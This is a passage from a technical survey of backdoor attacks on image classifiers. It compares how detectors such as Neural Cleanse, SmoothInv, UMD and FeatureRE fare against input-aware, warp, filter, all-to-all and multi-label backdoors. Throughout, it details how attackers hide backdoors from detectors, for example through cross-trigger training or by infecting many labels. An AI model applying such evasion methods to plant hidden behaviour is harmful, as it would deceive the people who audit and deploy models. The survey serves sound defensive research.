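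ISSBA was not among the ten attacks, but two of them, WaNet and BppAttack, also have faint triggers that cover the whole image. BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels in a picture. On CIFAR-10, this changes pixels by about 2.4 levels on average (root mean square) and by 5 at most, much less than ISSBA's noise.

The table below shows the average footprints of five of the attacks, on a scale from 0 (the smallest among the tested models) to 1 (the largest).

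| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

BppAttack had the smallest input footprint of the ten attacks, but its footprints inside the network were about as large as those of an ordinary patch. Grond, which an attacker trains to avoid conspicuous channels, had the smallest parameter footprint, although its trigger changes the image more than BppAttack's or WaNet's.

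One measurement compares a channel's activity on clean and triggered images. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the largest change in activity was 1.5 to 4.2 times as large for BppAttack and WaNet as for the BadNets patch, depending on the dataset. This may be because the network has to amplify a faint signal strongly before it can override the rest of the image. Across all the models, however, Tajalli and colleagues found only a weak tendency for smaller input footprints to go with larger parameter footprints (a rank correlation of −0.28).

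Neural Cleanse searches for changes in the pixels and uses none of these internal signs. Tajalli and colleagues found that the results of such defences were most closely related to the input footprint, while those of defences that prune or repair parts of the network were more closely related to the parameter footprint.

A defender could not use the same measurements instead, because almost all of them require the attacker's trigger or the poisoned training data. The one exception needs only the model's weights and estimates how much each channel can amplify its input. For BppAttack models with 5% triggered training images, the highest value was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of a clean model on all four datasets. For WaNet, it was nearly the same as in a clean model on two of the datasets. The value also varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds,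 so a small difference from a clean model is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Searching inside the network can also work without the trigger. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) reports that one such method detected four of five ISSBA models.

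## Triggers generated separately for each image

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) describes an attack in which a neural network makes a new trigger for every image. A trigger made for one image is not supposed to work on another. Each trigger consists of a mask and a pattern, which the attacker blends into the image with the same formula that Neural Cleanse uses.

This makes the attack a good test of whether detection requires a universal trigger. The blending formula can express every input-aware trigger exactly, but it cannot express WaNet's warps or most photo filters. Those also change pixels differently from image to image, so it is hard to tell whether the search fails because of that variation or because the formula cannot express them.

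### How the attacker trains the generator

The attacker trains the classifier and a trigger generator together, which requires full control of the training. The generator takes an image and returns a pattern for it, and a separate network produces the mask. TrojanVision, a software library with a version of the attack, keeps the masks small by penalizing mask values above 0.032. If every pixel of a 32 × 32 image had that value, the mask's L1 norm would be about 33, twice that of a solid 4 × 4 patch. Wang and colleagues could detect much larger fixed squares on images of this size.

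For each training image, the program picks one of three modes at random:

| Mode | Share of images | Trigger on the image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | None | Correct label |
| Attack | 10% | The image's own trigger | Target label |
| Cross-trigger | 10% | A trigger made for another image | Correct label |

The cross-trigger mode makes the classifier learn whether a pattern was generated for the image it appears on, rather than just recognize the generator's patterns.

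That is only possible if different images get different patterns. Left to itself, the generator settles on one pattern for everything, so Nguyen and Tran add a diversity term to the loss. For two images a and b with patterns g(a) and g(b), the term is:

‖a − b‖ / ‖g(a) − g(b)‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two images or two patterns. If the images are 10 units apart and their patterns are 5 units apart, the term is 2. If the patterns are only 0.1 units apart, the term is 100. The term therefore heavily penalizes giving nearly the same pattern to two different images.

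### A trigger for every image and one trigger for all

The backdoor and the search involve two similar statements:

- **What the backdoor guarantees:** for every image, there is a small mask and pattern that produces the target label.
- **What Neural Cleanse looks for:** there is a small mask and pattern that produces the target label for every image.

Even if the backdoor guarantees that every image has a trigger that works on it, the search may still fail because no single trigger has to work on all images. For example, a hypothetical model takes two-pixel images and outputs the target label only if one pixel is black and the other is white. Image A is black and grey, and image B is white and grey.

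| Trigger | Mask norm | Image A becomes | Image B becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Black, grey | White, grey |
| Paint the second pixel white | 1 | Black, white: target | White, white |
| Paint the second pixel black | 1 | Black, black | White, black: target |
| Paint the first pixel black and the second white | 2 | Black, white: target | Black, white: target |

Each image has a trigger with a norm of 1, but no trigger of that size works on both. The second pixel is grey in both images, so a fixed mask and pattern must give it the same colour in both. If that colour is white, the first pixel must be black in both images, so the trigger must overwrite it completely in image B. If that colour is black, the first pixel must be white, so the trigger must overwrite it completely in image A. The smallest universal trigger therefore replaces the whole picture, and a clean model also has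 such a trigger for every label.

In the inequality δ(target) ≤ |T|, T has to be a single trigger that works on all the images. An input-aware backdoor need not have such a trigger, even if the trigger for each image is small. It could still have one by accident, so experiments are needed to determine whether the search fails.

### Attack results

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on three datasets. Mismatched triggers are triggers made for a different image.

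| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.54% | 99.32% | 99.84% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 99.54% | 94.65% | 99.27% |
| Accuracy with mismatched triggers | 95.25% | 88.16% | 96.80% |

The triggers that the generator made for test images it had never seen worked almost every time. The model still classified most images correctly when they carried another image's trigger.

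Mismatched triggers reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on GTSRB, 4.3 on MNIST and 6.5 on CIFAR-10. The larger drop on CIFAR-10 suggests that some of its triggers also work on other images, but some of the errors may have a simpler cause, such as a pattern that hides part of the object. Even if the model predicted the target label in every error, a mismatched trigger would work on only about one image in eight.

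However, this is an average over many triggers. The CIFAR-10 figure would be about the same if roughly 8% of the triggers worked on nearly every image and the rest worked only on the images they were made for. Neural Cleanse would need only one trigger that works on nearly every image. Nguyen and Tran do not report how the errors are distributed among the triggers.

How reusable a trigger is across images also depends on the training. When Nguyen and Tran raised the share of cross-trigger images on CIFAR-10 from 2.5% to 50%, accuracy with mismatched triggers rose from about 80% to 93%, close to the accuracy on clean images.

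### Neural Cleanse and the role of cross-trigger training

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all three datasets, with anomaly indices below the threshold of 2. Nguyen and Tran show these indices only as bars in a chart. They explain that the trigger varies from image to image, so no small pattern can activate the backdoor on every image.

Variation alone is not enough, as Nguyen and Tran's own ablation study on CIFAR-10 shows:

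- **Without cross-trigger training,** the attack worked as well as before, but only about 10% of images with a mismatched trigger kept their correct label. Neural Cleanse easily detected this model, with an anomaly index of 9.43.
- **Without the diversity term,** training failed. The generator made the same pattern for every image, so the classifier had to assign the same triggered image to both its correct label and the target label. Every success rate stayed at 10%, which is chance level.
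- **Without either,** the model behaved like an ordinary BadNets model.

The model with an index of 9.43 was still trained with the diversity term, which pushes the generator towards different patterns for different images. But almost any of these patterns worked on almost any image, so each was close to a universal trigger. The search only had to find one of them, or something similar. Cross-trigger training removed these near-universal triggers. It has the same effect as WaNet's noise mode, which also trains the classifier to ignore changes that resemble the real trigger.

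Cross-trigger training only prevents the generator's own patterns from working as universal triggers. A mask and pattern that the generator would never produce could still work on every image. The low anomaly indices suggest that either no small trigger of this kind exists or the optimizer did not find one.

Triggers mostly fail on images other than the ones they were generated for, but they still work after blurring changes their pixels. When Nguyen and Tran blurred the CIFAR-10 images with a 5 × 5 filter, accuracy on clean images fell to 35%, while the attack still worked on 99.7%. A defender who measured trigger exclusivity by blurring triggers would therefore wrongly conclude that it was low.

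Later attacks also generate a separate trigger for each image, but not always for the same purpose. *DSBA* (2026) does this for self-supervised encoders, networks that learn to represent images without labels. Its training rewards triggers that keep working when the content of the image changes somewhat. This could make the triggers easier to reuse on other images, whereas cross-trigger training makes them harder to reuse.

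### Triggers that vary but are not tied to the image

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, had already developed three attacks with varying triggers. In each of them, the trigger is a small square that the attacker places at one of several positions:

- **Random Backdoor** fills the square with random colours.
- **BaN** (backdoor generating network) uses a neural network to turn random numbers into a pattern.
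- **c-BaN** (conditional BaN) also gives this network the target label, so that triggers for different labels can share the same positions.

These methods all generate random triggers without using the image, although *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes dynamic attacks in general as sample-specific. Salem and colleagues require any trigger to work on any image, so their models have many universal triggers. The attacker can therefore make several triggers for one photograph, or print one and stick it on an object.

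Salem and colleagues also found that a generator does not automatically produce varied patterns. BaN has no equivalent of the diversity term, and on MNIST its triggers looked very similar until the team added more randomness to the network.

Heat maps can show which image regions most influence the classifier's output. In Salem and colleagues' models, the trigger itself had the most influence, while in the input-aware models the influential regions were spread over the picture. Nguyen and Tran suggest that this spread occurs because the network has to match the trigger to the image's content.

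Neural Cleanse classified all of Salem and colleagues' models as clean, and some had a lower anomaly index than a clean model. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the variation in the triggers and to the presence of a backdoor in every label. They tested only models with both properties, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. The backdoor in every label is the more likely cause, because each label then has a small universal trigger and none stands out. Nguyen and Tran's model without cross-trigger training also had reusable triggers but only one target label, and Neural Cleanse detected it.

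### Inverting one image at a time

Every image in an input-aware model has its own small trigger, so a defender could run the search on one image at a time. But small changes computed for a single image can also make ordinary models give wrong labels. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how few pixels such a change needs. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for a small set of pixels that would make an ordinary classifier output a chosen wrong label. They succeeded every time. On CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels, the averages were as follows:

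| Wrong label | Pixels changed |
|---|---|
| Easiest label for each image | 5.9 |
| Random label | 13 |
| Hardest label for each image | 24 |

A mask that covers 13 pixels has a norm of at most 13, compared with 16 for a solid 4 × 4 patch. For a classifier of larger photographs, changing the prediction to a random label required altering 410 pixels, or about 0.5% of the image. Fewer pixels can be enough if any wrong label will do. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports an average of 2.62 pixels on CIFAR-10.

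A small mask for a single image is therefore not a sign of a backdoor. Comparing labels does not help either, because the easiest label in a clean model needs only about a quarter as many pixels as the hardest. The search might also miss the backdoor in a model that has one. If the attacker's trigger has a norm of 33 and an adversarial change needs only 13 pixels, the size penalty favours the adversarial change.

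In a related objection, a reviewer of Nguyen and Tran's paper questioned what the backdoor adds, because adversarial examples already give an attacker a different change for every image without tampering with the model (NeurIPS published reviews, 2020). The reviewer also noted that the triggers were very visible, and remained unconvinced after Nguyen and Tran replied.

One possible advantage of the backdoor is speed, because the generator produces a trigger in one step, while Carlini and Wagner's method runs an optimization on the model for every image. But an attacker may be able to get a fast generator without a backdoor. TrojanVision has an option that trains the generator without changing the classifier's weights, and calls the result a natural backdoor.

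Clean models can also have a separate small trigger for each image. A single small trigger that works across images is much better evidence of tampering, but it isn't perfect, because Neural Cleanse can also find working triggers for classes without a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) relates this to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on many images.

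### SmoothInv

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) presents SmoothInv, a method that recovers some triggers from a single clean image. SmoothInv searches for the trigger using a smoothed version of the classifier, as Sun, Agarwal and Kolter did to find substitute patches. It averages the backdoored classifier's probabilities over 40 noisy copies of the image, and one version uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from the copies before classifying them. An optimizer changes the image to raise the average probability of the target label. The search has no mask or size penalty, but the total change must stay within a fixed limit.

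The averaging matters because fragile adversarial changes tend to stop working when the noise varies. A change that keeps working is more likely to contain features that the classifier strongly associates with the target label, including the trigger.

Sun and Kolter tested the method on four backdoored models. They computed each change from one image and added it to other images. The table gives success rates averaged over ten starting images. The SmoothInv results are for the version without the diffusion model, and the plain search is the same optimization without the smoothing.

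| Attacker's trigger | Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse, one image | Plain search | SmoothInv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on the main object | 100% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 88.0% |
| 30 × 30 square, random position | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Nine-pixel pattern | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 99.5% |
| Single pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 84.9% | 99.5% |

SmoothInv's changes worked better than the attacker's trigger in three of the four models, and they often resembled it. For the polygon, SmoothInv produced a patch of green pixels on the main object, and for the two smallest triggers it changed the correct corner of the image. The plain search did surprisingly well on these small triggers, so an adversarial search can end up using the backdoor even without smoothing.

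These success rates assume that the defender knows the target label. To identify it, Sun and Kolter checked whether a change computed from one image also worked on others. They could not compare the changes by size, because all had the same size limit. In all four models, only changes towards the true target label worked on other images. Sun and Kolter leave the use of this property as a general backdoor detector to future work.

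An attacker can try to defeat the smoothing by training the model to ignore the trigger when an image is noisy. Sun and Kolter did this with the nine-pixel pattern, and SmoothInv's changes still worked on 88.8% of images.

All of these triggers are patches that look the same on every image. In a preprint of the same paper, Sun and Kolter write that SmoothInv does not work for image warps, Instagram filters or adaptive invisible triggers. They suspect SmoothInv's limit on total pixel change suits only patches. An input-aware trigger might fit within that limit, but the test for the target label would still be a problem.

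### Transfer between images

Other detectors also start from single images, then look for something the images share. *TOP* computes an adversarial change for each image, adds it to all the other images, and counts how often the label changes. For models trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the label changed in 8% of cases for clean models and 30% to 81% for backdoored ones.

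Two of the triggers in this experiment depend on the image. One of them makes three particular pixels dark if they were light and light if they were dark. No single painted colour can reproduce this trigger, but adversarial changes still transferred between images in 64% to 79% of cases. A backdoor with a varying trigger can therefore still respond to reusable changes, as the input-aware model without cross-trigger training also did.

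*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a different comparison, which needs only one clean image per class. For each label, the detector computes a universal mask and pattern, as well as a separate mask and pattern for every image. It then compares the activity that the two kinds of change produce in the network's second-to-last layer. For the target label of a backdoor, the activity should be similar, because both changes use the same shortcut. For other labels, the changes for individual images have no common shortcut.

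This test does not depend on mask size. Its average detection score was 0.99 on models with small shapes, watermarks and some other triggers, where guessing would give 0.5. However, Wang, Zhang and colleagues base it on the assumption that the backdoor has a shortcut that works regardless of the image.

SmoothInv, *TOP* and this detector distinguish a backdoor from ordinary adversarial examples by what different images have in common, not by the size of a mask. Cross-trigger training is designed to remove what the images have in common. If a defender recovered the correct trigger for one CIFAR-10 image, that trigger would fail on most others, just as an adversarial change would in a clean model. The model might still respond to some other change that transfers between images, but none of the three papers tests the input-aware attack.

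A defender could also search for a generator instead of a trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, defines trigger inversion as a search for one function that turns every input into a triggered one. This definition fits an input-aware backdoor, which has a single generator but no universal trigger. However, a flexible generator may also learn adversarial changes for a label that no backdoor targets, so finding one does not prove that a backdoor exists. *BadLLM-TG* avoids this problem by identifying the target label before training the generator, but it relies on how poisoned examples behave during training, which the buyer of a finished model cannot observe.

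## Models in which comparing labels by mask size cannot work

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when the trigger is a small white square, which the blending formula reproduces exactly. The outlier test needs most labels to be free of backdoors and their masks to be large and of roughly similar size. Some models do not meet these conditions. If such a model has a warp or filter backdoor and passes the test, the type of trigger may not be the reason it passed.

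### Two classes

Many classifiers have only two labels, such as "healthy" and "diseased". The search then returns two mask norms, a and b, where a is the smaller. Their median is the midpoint, (a + b)/2, and each norm lies (b − a)/2 away from it. The median absolute deviation is therefore also (b − a)/2, and both labels have the same anomaly index:

((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 · (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

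The norms cancel out of the index, so a two-class model with norms of 5 and 900 has the same index as one with norms of 400 and 410, and neither can reach the threshold of 2. Qiu, Ma and colleagues give the same proof in their critical evaluation of backdoor defences and conclude that Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model, whether or not it has a backdoor.

With three labels, the index can exceed 2, but this is weak evidence of a backdoor. The median absolute deviation is then the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring norms, so the lowest label's index exceeds 2 when its gap to the middle norm is more than about three times the gap between the middle and highest norms. If the norms of clean models were drawn uniformly at random from some range, the test would flag about a quarter of these models.

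The mask norms still contain useful information. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) trained classifiers on many two-class problems, including all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Within one dataset, the norms for target labels were generally separate from those for other labels. But the threshold between them depended on the dataset, since norms were commonly larger for 96 × 96 images than for 32 × 32 images, for both kinds of label. A defender with only one model would therefore not know what threshold to use.

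Xiang, Miller and Kesidis propose a statistic, expected transferability, that the defender computes separately for each label. For each clean image, the defender finds a small trigger that changes the image's label, then measures the share of other images in the same class whose labels the trigger also changes. If the average share exceeds one half, the defender reports a backdoor.

The threshold of one half comes from considering random pairs of images. Let p(both) be the probability that each image's trigger works on the other image, and p(neither) the probability that neither does. In the remaining pairs only one of the triggers works, and it is equally likely to be either. This gives:

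expected transferability = p(both) + (1 − p(both) − p(neither))/2 = 1/2 + (p(both) − p(neither))/2

In a clean model, a change that works on two images usually has to be larger than one that works on a single image, so most pairs fall into the "neither" group and the result is below one half. A backdoor gives the images a common shortcut, so most pairs fall into the "both" group.

With Neural Cleanse's own inversion method, the expected transferability test found every target label in 103 of 105 models with patch backdoors and passed 131 of 145 clean models. Two-class models therefore need a statistic other than mask size, and a better trigger formula would not help. Expected transferability would probably miss an input-aware backdoor with cross-trigger training, as would other tests of transfer between images.

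### Very deep networks

Qiu, Ma and colleagues also tested patch backdoors in four large networks. The triggers were the same patches they used to test ABS, and covered 3.5% of the image. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of network and dataset. Every backdoor worked on more than 99% of test images.

| Network | Layers | Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse on GTSRB |
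|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 19 | Flagged only the backdoored model | Flagged both models |
| ResNet-101 | 101 | Passed both models | Flagged both models |
| Inception-v4 | 150 | Passed both models | Passed both models |
| ResNeXt-152 | 152 | Passed both models | Passed both models |

Comparing labels by mask size correctly classified both the clean and the backdoored model only for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. It missed the backdoor in the ResNet-101 for CIFAR-10, whose trigger worked on 99.9% of images. That model's accuracy on clean images was 95.0%, nearly the same as the clean model's.

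Qiu, Ma and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes a trigger harder to recover. As the networks got deeper, the recovered triggers looked more like objects of the target class and less like the patch. The patch has a mask norm of only about 36, so if the search returned a larger mask, the optimizer missed a better solution. In that case, a better optimizer would help, but a more flexible formula would not. The false alarms on GTSRB are a separate problem, because clean models on that dataset also had an unusually small mask for some label.

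The four networks differ in design as well as depth, and there is only one pair of models for each combination, so these results do not show that depth alone is responsible.

### A different target for each class

In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the image's true class. In the usual version, the model labels every triggered image as the next class in the list. On CIFAR-10, it labels triggered airplanes as automobiles, triggered automobiles as birds, and so on through trucks, which it labels as airplanes.

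Suppose Neural Cleanse is testing the label "bird" and finds the attacker's exact trigger. This trigger makes the model classify automobiles as birds but sends the other classes to other labels, so it works on about 10% of the images instead of the required 99%. The same is true for every other label. To reach 99%, a mask has to override the content of most images, as it would in a clean model. The backdoor might still make the masks somewhat smaller, but each label is the target of exactly one class, so the effect would be similar for all labels and no label's mask would be unusually small.

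Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet's warping trigger in this arrangement, again with noise mode:

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success, all-to-all | Attack success, single target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.44% | 95.90% | 99.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 93.36% | 99.55% |
| GTSRB | 99.39% | 98.31% | 98.78% |
| CelebA | 78.73% | 78.58% | 99.33% |

The clean accuracies are those of the all-to-all models. Nguyen and Tran attribute the lower success rates to the changing target label. The model must recognize the correct class before it can choose the next one, so the attack can hardly succeed more often than the model classifies clean images correctly. On CelebA the two rates are almost equal, so the 78.58% success rate reflects a difficult classification task more than a weak trigger.

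Neural Cleanse flagged none of the four models. A white square with the same assignment of targets would also fail to send all images to one label, so this result is not evidence that the warp hid the backdoor. Searching with a formula that could reproduce the warp exactly would not help either, as long as the search required a single target for all classes.

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) searches for a trigger for each ordered pair of source and target classes. In an all-to-all CIFAR-10 model, the backdoor uses 10 of the 90 pairs. UMD then tests whether the trigger found for one pair also works for others. For example, a trigger that turns airplanes into automobiles should also turn automobiles into birds if it resembles the attacker's. UMD selects a group of pairs whose triggers work for one another but not for the remaining pairs, and checks whether the triggers in this group are unusually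 small.

In tests with various assignments of source and target classes, UMD's average detection accuracy exceeded that of the best earlier methods by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4 on GTSRB and 8 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. UMD can use any inversion method, including one based on the blending formula. Its advantage comes from searching by pairs of classes and comparing those pairs differently.

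### Source-specific backdoors

An attacker can also make a trigger work only on images from certain classes. For example, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse's standard search uses images from all classes, and the attacker's trigger fails on most of them. The mask has to change those images to the target label without using the backdoor, so it may be as large as the masks for clean labels.

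Wang and colleagues tested their remedy, a separate search for each source-target pair, on an MNIST model with a backdoor for one pair of digits. It detected the backdoor, but they did not try other datasets. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the computation needed to search all pairs, multiplying it by log N instead of N for a model with N labels. They leave the evaluation of this algorithm to future work.

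Searching by pairs creates another problem, because turning one class into another can be much easier than turning every class into it. Clean models may have small triggers for some pairs, which Xiang, Xiong and Li call intrinsic backdoors. Tao and colleagues' small trigger for turning sea turtles into kangaroos is an example. Such pairs cause false alarms if a defender looks only for small masks. UMD avoids many of these false alarms by requiring the triggers to work for several pairs.

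A backdoor with only one source class has only one source-target pair, so there is no second pair to compare it with. Xiang, Xiong and Li report that UMD still detects such backdoors because of "collateral damage", where the trigger also affects classes the attacker did not choose. An attacker could probably reduce this effect by adding triggered images of the other classes, correctly labeled, to the training data.

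### Several infected labels

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target label. The search may recover every trigger, but each additional infected label makes the baseline for comparing mask sizes less reliable.

The invented ten-label model from the introduction to the outlier test shows how this happens. Suppose the clean labels have mask norms between 60 and 85, and each new infection replaces the smallest remaining clean norm with 40.

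| Infected labels | Median norm | Anomaly index of an infected label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 71 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 71 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 71 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 56 | 0.67 |

The infected labels are equally easy to reach in every row, but the index falls below 2 once four labels are infected. With five infected, the infected and clean labels form two equal groups, and the index is the same as in a two-class model.

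Wang and colleagues found similar limits in real models. They could detect up to 3 infected labels out of 10 on MNIST, 8 out of 43 on GTSRB, 24 out of 65 on PubFig and 375 out of 1,283 on YouTube Face. They assume that attackers will not infect most labels because more backdoors increase the risk of detection. But on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, every label could have its own trigger without a loss of accuracy. On YouTube Face, the attack success rate began to drop noticeably when more than 15.6% of the labels were infected.

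In these GTSRB models, only the outlier test failed. All the infected labels still had smaller masks than the clean ones, and the recovered triggers looked similar to the originals. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious defender inspect the recovered triggers by eye, or retrain the model on correctly labeled images carrying all of those triggers. When every GTSRB label had a backdoor, this retraining reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

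A test that does not compare labels avoids the problem. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis calculated one such test's statistic, expected transferability, for models with one, two or three backdoors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The highest value for any label was between 0.65 and 0.99 in each backdoored model and at most 0.27 in each clean one. They tested only one model for each combination of dataset and number of backdoors, and the triggers were faint added patterns instead of patches.

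### Small triggers in clean models

Some labels are easy to reach even in a model that nobody has attacked. If one label is much easier to reach than the rest, Neural Cleanse can report a backdoor that does not exist. If many labels are easy to reach to different degrees, it can miss a real one. For example, a target label with a norm of 14 had an anomaly index of 5.5 when the other nine norms lay between 60 and 85. If the other norms were 20, 26, 35, 48, 60, 66, 72, 78 and 85, its index would be only about 1.3.

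Comparing labels by mask size probably cannot work for Nguyen and Tran's CelebA models, whose recovered patterns were small and sparse with or without a backdoor. Changing a few pixels may be enough to imitate makeup or a smile.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 such natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet, with at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24 of the patch type, and two other detectors found 53 and 65.

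In 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the most effective patch for each model worked on 76% to 96% of images, with an average of 88.3%. None was larger than the patches attackers had used in earlier work. In a clean VGG-16 network for ImageNet, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to one label. In another ImageNet model, the patch an attacker had planted covered 4.6% of the image. Neural Cleanse aims for a 99% success rate, so it might need somewhat larger masks for these labels.

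The training data seems to be the main cause. Most triggers built to work on three CIFAR-10 networks also worked on more than 70% of images when applied to networks with different designs, probably because the networks had learned the same superficial features from the same pictures. Training another model on the same data may therefore leave the same labels easy to reach.

Natural triggers have caused many errors in large tests. Liu, Shen and colleagues report in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* that existing detectors can produce hundreds of false alarms on models from rounds 2 to 4 of the TrojAI competition. Round 2 was especially difficult because it contained many natural backdoors.

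EX-RAY examines what a recovered trigger does inside the network. Suppose a trigger makes the model classify cats as birds. EX-RAY finds the smallest set of internal features that distinguishes cats with the trigger from cats without it, and the smallest set that distinguishes ordinary cats from ordinary birds. If the two sets overlap strongly, the trigger imitates features of a bird, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. If they differ, the trigger relies on features unrelated to birds, which suggests a planted backdoor.

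EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms that ABS produced on the TrojAI training models and on a set of ImageNet models, but missed backdoors rose by up to 30%. On the competition's hidden test models, it raised ABS's detection score from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. Guessing would score 0.5. ABS still produced the triggers, so the improvement came from judging them by their features as well as their size.

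An attacker can exploit this distinction by using part of an image from the target class as the trigger. Liu, Shen and colleagues cut pieces from a picture of a dog and used them as triggers for the label "dog". ABS with EX-RAY detected all ten models backdoored with the smallest piece but only half of those backdoored with the largest. But the largest piece also made clean models label 70% of images as dogs, so the attacker gained little from planting a backdoor. Reese and colleagues similarly write that natural trojans make it hard to distinguish a flawed model from one that someone has attacked.

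### More flexible formulas and false alarms

A more flexible trigger formula gives the search more ways to reach clean labels, so it could cause more false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* also searched the 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for natural versions of other triggers, allowing changes no larger than those in the corresponding attacks. The table shows the success rate of the best trigger found in each model, averaged over all 20.

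| Kind of trigger | Average success rate in clean models |
|---|---|
| Faint noise, as in ISSBA | 95.5% |
| Learned style, as in DFST | 89.8% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Blended picture | 86.4% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% |
| Input-aware pattern | 57.7% |
| Warp, as in WaNet | 31.5% |

A detector that searches for faint noise or a learned style could therefore find a working trigger in almost any of these clean models, and would still need a way to tell natural triggers from planted ones. Warps are the exception, and the researchers suggest that clean models rarely respond to them because such distortions do not occur in ordinary pictures. A search restricted to warps might thus have a better baseline than Neural Cleanse's search for masks. But the researchers approximated warps with a general image transformation, so a search designed for warps might find more natural warp triggers in clean models.

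## Comparative tests and what the alternative methods reveal

Most results on warps, filters and generated triggers come from the papers that introduced the attacks, and each paper used its own models and settings. Several later papers ran the same detectors on several kinds of backdoor. In these tests, detectors based on the blending formula found nearly all patch backdoors and about half of the WaNet backdoors, but few or none of the filter and input-aware ones. The later papers also propose methods that change one or two parts of Neural Cleanse, such as the formula or the optimizer, which helps show which part causes each failure.

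### Detection rates under the same conditions

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* presents FeatureRE, the method that detected four of five ISSBA models. To compare it with older detectors, the researchers trained 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each kind of trigger, along with 20 clean ones, and gave every detector ten clean images per class. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with the same network and dataset. The table below shows how many of 20 models each detector flagged, with a dash for a missing count. It combines the two tests because they come from largely the same researchers and have identical results for K-Arm.

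| Detector | Patch | Filter | WaNet | Input-aware | Clean (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | – | 1 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | – | 3 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| ABS | 18 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | – | 1 |

Neural Cleanse flagged two filter models but also one clean model, so it barely detected the filter. K-Arm missed every filter backdoor, even though its separate mask for each colour channel can express a tint. ABS found 13, more than any other older method, probably because it also searches for a filter kernel. On the input-aware attack, K-Arm, DeepInspect and ABS each found at most four backdoored models, and TABOR's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

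Inversion fails only partly on WaNet. Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, DeepInspect and ABS each found 8 to 11 of the 20 models, with at most two false alarms. In smaller tests with ten WaNet models per dataset, K-Arm found five on MNIST and four on GTSRB, and ABS found seven and five. No mask and pattern can copy a warp, so these models probably had small substitute triggers. Noise mode does not seem to have prevented this. Wang, Mei and colleagues describe WaNet as an attack that modifies the training process, which suggests that their models used noise mode.

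TABOR detected only three WaNet models and raised three false alarms. It penalizes scattered masks, and the substitute trigger that Nguyen and Tran recovered from a WaNet model trained without noise mode was a set of scattered points. The penalty may therefore have removed the masks that would have revealed the backdoor.

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with their own models and three network designs. The table shows how many of the 20 models in each group Neural Cleanse flagged.

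| Network | Patch | Blended noise | WaNet | Input-aware | BppAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 18 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse again detected about half of the WaNet models (34 of 60), this time with no false alarms on 60 clean models. It detected none of the 60 input-aware models. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels, used the same kind of trigger in all three networks, but Neural Cleanse detected it only in VGG-16. The network as well as the trigger must therefore affect whether a small substitute exists, or whether the search can find it.

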